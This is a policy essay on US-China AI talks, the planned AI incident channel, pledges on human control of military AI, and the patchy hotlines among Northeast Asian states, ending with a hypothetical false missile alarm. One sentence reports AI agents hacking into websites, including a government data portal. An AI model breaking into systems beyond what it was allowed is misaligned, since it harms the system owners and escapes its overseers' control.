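The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the session as preparation for later work, but it went badly even as preparation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

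Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

The first session of this new dialogue took place around the trade talks of 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the trade talks, and the dialogue is formally part of the trade consultation mechanism. China's Commerce Ministry set this out in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

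Days later, at the Washington summit, the United States and China announced, in nearly the same words, a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls it "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House fact sheet calls it a "bilateral communication channel", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither announcement defined an incident or identified who would answer a call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

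Bessent seems to have had mostly civilian dangers in mind. In an interview reported in Chinese in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the risks he listed were runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. His remarks don't exclude military failures, but if an American general's warning software malfunctioned, the news would apparently have to go from the Pentagon to the Treasury, then to a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade talks, and from there to the Chinese army.

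Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends housing the channel in civilian rather than military agencies because military contacts may be more vulnerable to political shocks. It would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. These limits might well help the channel survive, but they would make it hard to use for an intrusion into a military network until someone had worked out who was responsible.

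In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche described a case that falls between the two. If AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

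Chinese officials had specific plans for the next session. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an account from a Chinese state-media outlet that had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. It listed the questions to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. A military channel should address the same questions. Experts had already worked on what counts as a major risk at an unofficial dialogue in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 Chinese and American participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University.

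UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next official session was due on 27 November 2026. By early December, neither government had published a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. So far the two governments have agreed to build an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that anyone can use it.

Secrecy and the link with trade could limit the channel even once it works. Trump said in September that the United States was well ahead and "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A useful report about an escaped model would reveal some of what the model can do, and one about a military system would reveal more. On trade, the presidents extended their truce by only two months in September, and Chinese negotiators could again ask for advanced chips in return for safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that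 Washington should refuse any such exchange.

### What the presidents have said about human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. China's official account also included the nuclear point. The statement created no procedure and no way to check compliance.

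The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that detects launches, combines the data or ranks the options. An error in that software could decide the outcome. For example, a president who orders a nuclear strike after seeing a false warning has still kept human control over the decision.

The understanding of November 2026 is broader but rests on much weaker evidence. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three remarks appear in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

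The two wordings do not mean the same thing. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a single target, or perhaps deciding that a radar track is a missile, whereas "no major military operation" would require a person only at the start of a campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has answered, or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

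The 2026 understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. The Chinese version is vaguer and contains nothing specific to armed forces. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A new arrangement can safely cite the 2024 statement as a shared commitment, but the 2026 understanding is better treated as one American official's description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it.

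Even the broadest version would change little if the human accepted whatever the machine proposed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The American officers who review Maven's target lists already count as "involved", no matter how little time they have for each target.

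### The Shenzhen declaration and the nuclear gap

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, for the first ever meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration has four short points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the nuclear passage, as given in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation.

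The declaration sets no date, format or level for that dialogue. It also does not mention AI, although Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reported a pledge of closer cooperation on AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Putin acknowledged afterwards that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

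The promise could still matter. China has long refused to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, but talks about risk would avoid that objection, since they need not cover the number of warheads. AI in early warning would fit under "reducing nuclear risks" without changing the text. Global Times reported that Xi also called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms at the summit. Japan and South Korea, where American forces would be among the first to detect a launch, are not part of the promised dialogue.

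Washington and Beijing currently have no regular talks on nuclear weapons, though their officials held one round of arms control talks in November 2023. The two countries also have no agreement to notify each other of missile launches. China told the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it could choose not to next time.

Their contacts on space and cyber are also thin. In 2015 the two governments arranged an emergency link for problems in orbit, mainly to avoid collisions. In 2025 China's space agency warned NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own, which a NASA official described as a first. This shows that technical staff can solve a shared problem quickly when neither side suspects an attack. A 2015 deal on cybercrime also included a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, but the dialogue's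 successor met only once, in 2017.

The United States and Russia have older and broader arrangements. The last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, but a 1988 agreement still requires them to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches. Russia used the link for these notices in November 2024 to notify the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

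### Japan and China

Japan and China started their Maritime and Aerial Communication Mechanism in June 2018. It consists of regular meetings between defence officials, a hotline between the ministries, and common methods for ships and aircraft to contact each other directly. The hotline did not open until 2023.

An incident on 6 December 2025 tested the mechanism. Japan said that Chinese carrier-based fighters had directed their radars at Japanese fighters south-east of Okinawa. A fighter can use its radar to search or to aim a weapon, and the other pilot may have only seconds to judge which. China said it had announced the flight training beforehand, and it released a recording of a radio call between ships. Japan's defence minister accepted that a Japanese destroyer had received a call, but said the call had lacked the times and locations that Japan needed. Japan reportedly also tried the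 hotline and got no answer.

So a message got through, but it had too little detail to be useful. A report about a malfunctioning AI system could easily fail in the same way, for instance if the sender disclosed the fault but not which data to distrust.

The mechanism formally remains in place, though relations have been poor since Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. It does not cover missiles, satellites, cyber attacks or nuclear weapons, so Japan would have to query a suspicious missile track through ordinary diplomats or ask Washington to raise it with Beijing.

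### The Korean peninsula

North and South Korea once had several working communication lines, including a liaison line at the border village of Panmunjom and military lines near both coasts. North Korea stopped answering them on 7 April 2023 and has given no public sign of resuming.

The two defence ministers had signed a far more detailed agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018. It stopped live-fire artillery exercises near the land border, set up no-fly zones and created buffer areas at sea. It also set out how each military should respond to an apparent violation. On land and at sea, units would broadcast two warnings and fire two rounds of warning shots before taking military action. A similar four-step sequence applied to aircraft. These steps gave commanders time to find out whether an intrusion was accidental, and faster AI-assisted targeting tends to remove that time.

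Seoul suspended the no-fly provisions in November 2023, after North Korea launched a spy satellite. Pyongyang abandoned the whole agreement the next day, and Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement in stages. Seoul can reinstate limits on its own exercises and flights without the North, but the warning sequence protects both sides only if the North follows it too.

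The line at Panmunjom that has outlasted the others connects the North Korean army with the United Nations Command, the American-led body that oversees the 1953 armistice. North Korea used it in October 2024 to announce that it would cut the roads and railways to the South. The line exists for border matters, but in an emergency it might be the fastest way for an American officer to tell the North Korean army that an alarm was false. Washington can also contact North Korean diplomats at the United Nations in New York, though that route is less suited to a crisis lasting minutes than to written messages.

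### China, Russia and the remaining pairs

Russia is the only country with which China has agreed to exchange advance notice of missile launches. Their 2009 agreement, extended in 2020 for another ten years, covers certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. It shows that Chinese officials know how to run such a system and do not object to notification in principle, but because Russia is a partner, it does not show that Beijing would accept the same terms with Washington. The agreement also deals with planned launches, so it would not cover a false alarm in which no launch was planned.

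The other pairs have even less. South Korea has telephone lines to the Chinese military and agreed in 2021 to a line between its air force and Russia's. Japan and Russia have had an agreement on preventing incidents at sea since 1993. China cut official contact with Taiwan's government in 2016, and the two have no known military hotline, although a war between them is one of the region's main dangers.

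In the table, "none" means no known standing channel for that subject. Diplomats can usually still pass a message, but not quickly.

| Rival pair | Ships, aircraft and borders | Missiles | Cyber | Space | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Regular meetings, encounter rules and a telephone line; new memorandum promised | No agreement; voluntary notice in 2024 | 2015 arrangement lapsed | Emergency link from 2015; collision warnings | Talks promised in Shenzhen | Dialogue started; incident channel promised |
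| United States and Russia | Agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Link agreed in 2013; present use unclear | None | Older risk-reduction agreements; talks promised in Shenzhen | None |
| United States and North Korea | Panmunjom line, through the UN Command | None | None | None | None | None |
| Japan and China | 2018 mechanism with a hotline | None | None | None | None | None |
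| Japan and Russia | Agreement on incidents at sea, 1993 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Japan and North Korea | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| South Korea and North Korea | Lines unanswered since 2023; 2018 agreement not in operation | None | None | None | None | None |
| South Korea and China | Military telephone lines | None | None | None | None | None |
| South Korea and Russia | Air force line agreed in 2021 | None | None | None | None | None |
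| China and Taiwan | No official line since 2016 | None | None | None | None | None |

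## Explain why the channels were built separately, and which reasons still hold

The channels are separate because different officials built them at different times to solve different problems. No government intended the gap this left between missile warning and cyber defence. Some of the original problems have gone away and can be ignored, but a cross-domain arrangement that ignores the rest will probably fail.

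### Washington wanted to control its allies one at a time

The oldest cause is the American alliance system. Political scientists call it "hub and spokes" because each ally deals with Washington and has little to do with the others. In *Powerplay*, Victor Cha (2010) explains this design as a way to restrain allies as well as defend them. Cha defines a "powerplay" as an alliance between unequal partners that gives the stronger one as much control as possible over the weaker one's actions.

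In the early 1950s, two of Washington's firmest anti-communist allies, Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan, wanted to resume civil wars. Rhee spoke openly of marching north. Chiang funded guerrillas who raided China from Burma, and President Eisenhower worried that Chiang would pull the United States into a nuclear war. American officials had reason to keep their distance from such reckless allies, but felt unable to abandon either man because they believed in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow.

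US officials tied Rhee and Chiang closely to Washington and adjusted aid according to how the two leaders behaved. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), Cha described how Eisenhower refused to approve a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas. Rhee and Chiang both proposed some kind of Asian NATO, but Washington showed little interest because it could control each ally better separately than in a multilateral alliance.

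This explanation fits Japan less well, since no Japanese leader was trying to start a war. The American diplomat John Foster Dulles suggested a wider group of maritime states that included Japan. Australia and New Zealand refused because they still feared Japan, and the Japanese government preferred a treaty with the United States alone.

Hemmer and Katzenstein had already raised a problem with such explanations in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002). After the Second World War the United States was far stronger than both its European and Asian allies, so a general wish to keep control should have produced separate alliances on both continents. Fear of Japan is not enough to explain the difference either, because Europeans feared Germany at least as much, and Washington pushed them to accept Germany. Hemmer and Katzenstein argue that the alliances differed because American officials saw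 Europeans as members of their own community who would soon recover their strength, and Asians as alien and in some ways inferior.

Hemmer and Katzenstein admit that the evidence on where this feeling came from is sketchy. Their main case is also SEATO, a 1954 pact for Southeast Asia that left out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Cha reasonably replies that Europe had no Rhee or Chiang. His control argument seems strong for South Korea and Taiwan, but explaining Japan's case probably requires some of Hemmer and Katzenstein's argument too.

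Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, puts less weight on the United States and more on a norm against collective defence that Asian governments developed themselves. That norm might still prevent a regional alliance, but it is no obstacle to a procedure for reporting a faulty radar, because that would not commit anyone to fight.

The original reasons for building the channels separately no longer hold. Washington now wants Japan and South Korea to work together, and Cha calls the region's bilateralism "a historical artifact". However, the old habits and communications links remain. For decades, Japan and South Korea got what they wanted from the United States and had little reason to build anything with each other, which is partly why missile-tracking data still passes between them through Hawaii. But this warning link also shows that the three governments can add a shared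 function without a new treaty.

### Japan and South Korea kept falling out

The best evidence for how much Japan–South Korea disputes matter comes from three episodes, in 2012, 2018 and 2019.

South Korea and Japan were due to sign an agreement on military secrets in Tokyo at 4 p.m. on 29 June 2012, but Seoul called it off less than an hour beforehand. The Korea Times' *Korea postpones signing controversial military pact with Japan* (2012) describes the backlash. Many South Koreans resented any military agreement with their former colonial ruler, and some critics called the pact a pardon for wartime atrocities, including the sexual slavery of Korean women. There was also anger that the cabinet had approved it three days earlier without warning the public. The ruling party asked the government to consult the National Assembly first, and the two countries did not sign GSOMIA, the agreement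 they use today, until four years later. The government could have avoided approving the pact in secret, but no change to its wording would have removed the resentment over colonial rule.

The 2018 episode is the most useful for thinking about AI because it was an argument over sensor data. On 20 December, a Japanese patrol aircraft was photographing a South Korean destroyer and a rescue vessel in the Sea of Japan. Tokyo said the destroyer aimed its fire-control radar at the plane several times, which a ship normally does just before it shoots. Seoul denied this and accused the plane of flying threateningly low near a humanitarian rescue. The Japanese crew called the ship on three radio frequencies and got no answer. South Korea first said reception was poor and the destroyer had made out only the words "KOREA COAST". It later said its radio operators had misheard.

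According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel*, Tokyo then offered twice to settle the matter by comparing the radar waves its aircraft had recorded with the capabilities and usage records of the South Korean radar. Seoul refused both times, and its spokesperson called the proposals "extremely rude". This is only Tokyo's version, and it does not give Seoul's reasons. One was probably that the comparison would have shown Japan a lot about how a South Korean warship's radar works.

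Two American allies that already had an agreement for sharing secrets could not establish whether a radar had been pointed at an aircraft in clear weather. A dispute over why a sensor-fusion system reported a missile would be harder to settle, because it would involve several sensors, probably in more than one country, and software whose output even its owners may struggle to understand.

CSIS's *South Korea and Japan Cement Bilateral Security Ties* describes the two countries' defence relations as "essentially on ice" until June 2024. The settlement, which took more than five years to reach, did not decide who was right. Japan Ministry of Defense's *Joint Press Statement* (2024) records that the two navies had written a document on how their ships, aircraft and headquarters should communicate, and that officials would regularly review how well it worked. A new arrangement could also begin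 with rules for talking after an incident that do not depend on agreeing who caused it.

In 2019 the trouble began outside defence, when Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korea needs for semiconductors and display screens, and decided to remove the country from a list of preferred trading partners. Seoul saw this as punishment in a dispute over Japan's colonial rule, and on 22 August it announced that it would end GSOMIA. South Korean officials asked how they could share intelligence with a government that did not trust them with chemicals. Kim (2019) reported in *South Korea cancels Japan intelligence-sharing deal amid trade dispute* that Japan's foreign minister called the linking of trade and security "absolutely unacceptable".

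Seoul suspended the termination on 22 November, six hours before the agreement was due to expire. It also paused its World Trade Organization complaint against Japan while the two sides discussed export controls (The Korea Times, 2019), and it kept the right to end the agreement at any time. South Korea formally withdrew its termination notice only in March 2023.

Losing GSOMIA would not have stopped all exchange. Zhao (2019), in *Why You Should Care Whether Japan and South Korea Keep Sharing Intel*, explained that the two countries would have fallen back on the 2014 arrangement through Washington, which was slower and required a separate decision for each exchange. Having a second, seemingly redundant route for the same secrets gave them a backup in 2019.

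These disputes limit military cooperation less than they used to. IGCC's *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan* points to Freedom Edge, a joint exercise with the United States that has survived changes of leader in all three countries. In August 2026, a dispute over the property of Koreans who had collaborated with Japanese rule reached the National Assembly. Two weeks later the exercise went ahead with no noticeable opposition, even though South Korea had a progressive government and many observers had expected such a government to end it. The Jakarta Post's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearization goal, closer defense ties* (2026) reports that the two countries' defence ministers have also discussed an agreement to supply each other's forces with fuel, food and ammunition.

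The causes of the quarrels between Japan and South Korea remain. In February 2026, Seoul protested over a Japanese event about the islands that South Korea controls and calls Dokdo, and that Japan calls Takeshima. Anyone designing a cross-domain arrangement can reasonably expect both governments to join now, but should also expect one of them to threaten to leave at some point.

### The supplier of a secret controls it

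Intelligence agencies follow a rule called originator control, under which the government that supplied a secret decides who else may see it and for what purpose. A Japanese officer who holds an American satellite image cannot pass it to Seoul without American permission, even if Seoul needs it. National laws also punish leaks, and in Japan leaking the most sensitive category of secret carries up to ten years in prison. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs American nuclear weapons information. An American officer with permission to share a missile track may therefore not be allowed to discuss how US nuclear forces are responding to it.

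A dispute in 2026 showed how strongly Washington enforces the rule. On 6 March, South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told a parliamentary committee that North Korea had a uranium enrichment site at Kusong. South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency later called the site's details a "joint secret" of the two allies, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Seoul at first maintained that the information came from open sources. Washington treated the disclosure as a leak and told Seoul in early April that it would restrict some satellite intelligence on North Korea.

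The restrictions were still in force in October. The Korea Times' *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (2026) quotes Nam Sung-wook, a professor in Seoul, who attributed the restrictions to deep American distrust of particular South Korean officials and did not expect them to end soon.

The quarrel over a remark about a nuclear site also seems to have affected the cyber channel. When the three-way working group on North Korean hacking met in June, South Korea's foreign ministry officials attended, but its National Intelligence Service stayed away at Washington's request. The Straits Times' *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* reported that this came out during a parliamentary audit. The service called its exclusion a misunderstanding that the two sides later resolved, according to UA.News' *Seoul says intelligence sharing with US remains active despite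 restrictions*.

Originator control still applies in full, and no realistic arrangement will abolish it, because governments would share less if they lost control over what they had shared. Intelligence agencies often work around it by writing a report in two parts, with the sources above a line and a short conclusion below it that more people may read. A warning about a faulty system could consist only of the lower part, such as "Do not rely on tracks from this radar until further notice." That is what a commander in another country most needs to know, and it reveals very little about the radar except that it is out of action. Because it reveals that much, even this message would need approval, but officials could approve a few standard messages in advance.

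### Each channel belongs to a ministry or a command

Diplomats, military commanders and the US Treasury each run some of these channels. They have separate budgets, clearances and superiors, and none is required to tell the others about a fault.

The two American alliances also plan for different wars. In *The “Core Problem” for Trilateral Security Cooperation* (2024), a former Japanese military leader wrote that the US–Japan alliance had long worked as "sword and shield", with American forces attacking and Japanese forces defending, while the US–South Korea alliance focused only on North Korea. The three militaries had put little effort into joint plans for a war in Korea or over Taiwan. The article described linking the first Freedom Edge exercise to a new diplomatic framework as closer to public relations, because the armed forces could have held the exercise anyway.

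If the armed forces can exercise together without a new framework, they can probably also exchange fault reports without one. The Freedom Edge exercise now combines air, maritime, missile-defence and cyber units in one training environment, so the armed forces already practise across domains, while the policy offices are further behind.

Ownership is formally the easiest cause to remove, because a minister can order each office to name a contact and pass on certain warnings without parliamentary approval. Incentives are harder to change. A command that reports a fault in its own system embarrasses itself in front of its superiors and allies, and if the fault clears within ten minutes, the command could have kept it quiet. An order to report will work better if officers trust that a false alarm will not count against them.

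### Seoul worries about North Korea, Tokyo and Washington also about China

The 2014 information-sharing arrangement and the three-way cyber group both cover only North Korea. This limit was the main condition for South Korea's participation, or at least a major one. North Korea is South Korea's main military problem, and South Korean leaders have been wary of joining anything that Beijing could call an anti-China coalition. Japan also has to plan for Chinese forces around its southern islands.

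The difference is real but less absolute than the agreements' titles suggest. During the 2012 controversy, South Korean officials defended the planned agreement partly on the grounds that it would help the two countries share intelligence on China. The GSOMIA the two countries eventually signed is not limited to any one opponent.

This reason still holds where an arrangement is defined by a named enemy. It matters much less where the arrangement is defined by an effect, such as the loss of a warning satellite or a false track in the shared picture. Officials would then have to report what had failed, without first deciding whether North Korea, China or a software update was to blame. Seoul might still hesitate once the evidence began to point to Beijing, but by then the allies would have had the warning and would be arguing about what to do next.

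### China thinks guardrails make American risk-taking safer

The causes so far explain the gaps among allies, but the most important obstacle between rivals is that China does not fully accept the purpose of such channels. American officials have repeatedly proposed guardrails against escalation, and Chinese officials reply that these may only encourage the United States to continue its reckless behaviour, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Avoiding Nuclear Danger in Northeast Asia*.

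Beijing seems to see hotlines and encounter rules as protecting an American activity that ought to stop. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese forces do not routinely patrol off California. The danger of a collision is one of the few things that might persuade Washington to keep its distance. By reducing that danger, hotlines and encounter rules make it easier for American forces to come close.

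Beijing objects to the alliances in a similar way. Cha told the Carnegie Council that Chinese officials have called them selfish, exclusive and even "Cold War dinosaurs". Zhao wrote that China strongly suspected Japan and South Korea of helping to build a "mini-NATO" against it by sharing intelligence. On this view, the alliances are the source of the region's danger, and a scheme that connects their channels more tightly increases it, even if its proponents call it a safety measure.

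The Federation of American Scientists attributes China's resistance to dissatisfaction with the United States' ability to project military power across the region. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute the objection, because people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. A country that wants American forces to leave also has no obvious reason to make it safer for them to stay.

The objection is strongest for ships and aircraft, because the United States chooses how close to go. It is much weaker for a faulty warning system. A false alarm can happen even when every American ship is in port, and China would be among the victims if Washington believed it. Beijing could answer that a channel for false alarms makes it safer to keep American warning radars and missile defences near China. It could also suspect that Washington would call a deliberate act a malfunction. Both worries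 are fair, but neither means China would be better off without an explanation.

China's behaviour also suggests that the objection applies only in some cases. China still attends the maritime safety talks, has agreed to a channel for AI incidents, and has apparently exchanged advance notice of some intercontinental missile tests with the United States. Beijing is more likely to accept a proposal that concerns faults in warning systems and does not try to regulate how close American forces may come.

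### The case for leaving the channels apart

There is a serious argument that the division is not a problem, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Scholars call a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge a "regime complex". In *Powerplay*, a 2016 book with the same title as the earlier article, Cha takes the idea from the political scientists Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier and applies it to Asia. Cha accepts the usual complaints that such a patchwork duplicates work, does little to prevent trouble and makes it hard to say who is responsible. But Cha considers complexity an advantage in a region with so many old hatreds and different kinds of government, because the countries most directly interested in a problem can work on it without waiting for the others. *Asia's Regional Architecture*, a book by the political scientist Andrew Yeo, likewise finds that the patchwork both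 complicates and advances cooperation.

One advantage of separate channels is that governments can agree on them quickly. The allied missile-warning link went from promise to operation in thirteen months, which is fast for a military project involving three countries. A larger group with a longer agenda might have taken longer. But much of the delay in large negotiations comes from the number of governments, and the same three could extend their arrangement to cyber and space faults without adding any others.

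Specialists also work better with other specialists. Two radar engineers can sort out a bad track in a short call, and a diplomat on the line would only slow them down. This arrangement works less well when the cause of a problem lies outside everyone's speciality. If an intruder has altered a radar's data further along the network, the engineers may spend an hour checking a radar that works perfectly. They need to know which cyber expert to call, though that expert need not attend every meeting.

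Separate channels also limit how far secrets spread, as the Kusong dispute suggests. If every domain had shared one pool of intelligence, Washington might have responded to the leak by cutting off access to all of it. A cross-domain arrangement should therefore not create a common database. Channels can share short conclusions without naming the sources, while the underlying intelligence stays where it is.

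The best argument for separation is that a dispute in one domain cannot then stop cooperation in the others. In April 2026, while Washington was withholding satellite intelligence on North Korea's nuclear sites, the allies went on sharing information about missile launches as normal, according to The Korea Times (2026). South Korea's military chief said in October that the restrictions had not affected readiness. Under a single agreement, Washington might have had to choose between suspending all sharing and suspending none.

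Research on issue linkage, the practice of making a deal on one subject depend on another, gives mixed support to this argument. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linkage can rescue a negotiation when each subject alone would mostly benefit one side. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, showed in 1983 that adding subjects can also destroy an achievable deal. The GSOMIA crisis had elements of both. Seoul nearly ended the agreement because it linked intelligence to trade, then found a way out by pausing its trade complaint and the termination together. Having separate agreements did not prevent this linkage, because a government that is angry enough can link them anyway.

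Even so, a designer can avoid making linkage easier by sharing information between channels while keeping their bargains separate. Each channel would keep its own agreement, members and obligations, and would gain only a duty to alert the others when a fault could affect them. No state would have to make a concession on satellites to receive a warning about radars. If Japan and South Korea stopped their cyber cooperation, the missile-warning link would continue under its own terms.

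This reply has a weak point, because governments can bargain with information too. Seoul threatened to withhold it in 2019, and Washington did withhold it in 2026. But governments do not treat all information alike. Washington cut back on intelligence about nuclear sites, which South Korea valued and the United States could withhold at little risk to itself. It kept sharing launch data, which both countries need within minutes and which American troops in South Korea also depend on. A notice that the shared radar picture is wrong is like launch data, because a government that withheld it would put its own forces at risk.

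## Trace one incident through the separate channels

Following an incident through the separate channels is a fair way to test whether they would do harm in an emergency. The incident here is invented, but the channels are those that existed in late 2026.

A South Korean radar detects what may be a ballistic missile rising from near Pyongyang. Twenty minutes earlier, the data from an American infrared warning satellite became patchy, and nobody yet knows why. The cause could be a software update, a solar storm, a broken part or deliberate interference. North Korea has announced nothing. Relations have been bad for a week, and forces on both sides are on alert.

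### How much time there is

Published estimates put a missile's flight time at about four minutes from the Pyongyang area to Seoul, ten to Japan and thirty to the continental United States. The Japanese government illustrates its ten-minute figure with a launch in February 2016, when a North Korean rocket passed over Japan's far south-western islands, 1,600 km from the launch site, about ten minutes after lift-off.

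| Minutes and seconds | Seoul | Japan | Continental United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 4:00 | 10:00 | 30:00 |
| Detection | −1:00 | −1:00 | −1:00 |
| Processing and sensor fusion | −0:30 | −0:30 | −0:30 |
| Relay to the command post | −0:30 | −0:30 | −0:30 |
| Decision | −1:00 | −1:00 | −1:00 |
| Left for checking the alert and acting on it | 1:00 | 7:00 | 27:00 |

The flight times and the one minute allowed for detection are based on published figures, but the other rows are fairly optimistic assumptions. When North Korea fired a missile over Hokkaido in August 2017, Japan's public alert went out about four minutes after launch, and the missile reached the island about three minutes later.

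In one minute, an officer in Seoul can ask one question of someone who is already on the line. An officer in Tokyo might make two phone calls if they had the right numbers, but neither officer would have time to convene a working group.

These limits apply to sirens and interceptors. They do not force anyone to retaliate, because a single missile could not destroy the American or South Korean armed forces, and leaders could wait to see what it hit. The more dangerous decisions would probably come over the next few hours, when commanders might disperse aircraft, raise the readiness of nuclear forces or prepare to strike North Korean launchers. Pyongyang would notice some of this activity without knowing the reason for it. Malik, in *Nuclear faultlines and South Korea's choices*, compares the peninsula with the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and argues that the peninsula's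 short distances and densely packed forces leave even less room for error.

### Who would hold the missing facts

At each step between the radar and the decision, somebody outside the missile-warning link would probably know something important.

| Step | Missing fact | Where it would sit | Who would probably not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The satellite's data have been unreliable for 20 minutes | With American satellite operators; the nearest channels are the bilateral space agreements | Radar crews in South Korea and Japan |
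| Fusion software | The track on the screen rests on one radar | With the command that runs the software, and its supplier; no channel between governments | Anyone who receives only the finished track |
| Data link | Network defenders are investigating odd traffic | In Washington's separate cyber channels with Tokyo and Seoul | Missile-warning operators and the other ally |
| Command post | A headquarters has raised its readiness as a precaution | In each alliance's own command and nuclear consultations | The other ally, Pyongyang and Beijing |
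| Human | Whether North Korea launched anything | With the North Korean army, through the Panmunjom line | All three allied leaders |

The table follows the channels' published remits, but people may do more than these require. US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii hosts the warning hub and has its own space and cyber staff, so a duty officer there could plausibly learn most of these facts. Tokyo and Seoul would then depend on that officer thinking to tell them.

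**The sensor.** The tracking data that Washington shares with its allies would show the satellite where it should be, but wouldn't help explain the problem. If interference was the cause, Beijing or Moscow might have the explanation. The closest available channel is the 2015 emergency link between Washington and Beijing for trouble in orbit.

The best-known satellite false alarm occurred in September 1983, when sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new Soviet warning system to report five American missiles. It ended when Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He distrusted the new system, had no confirmation from ground radars, and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

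The missing fact about the fusion software is how it treats a gap in its data. It might lower its confidence, ignore the satellite, or extend the radar track with an estimate. The engineers who built it would know, but they do not take part in any allied channel. A small example of the problem occurred in April 2023, when Japanese software generated a false second missile from confusing radar data.

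A more serious American case shows how a doubtful conclusion can come to be treated as fact. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises the CNN story, an analyst at the special operations headquarters for the Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine public information together with secret intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and other officials treated it as one. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked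 more closely and discovered the error.

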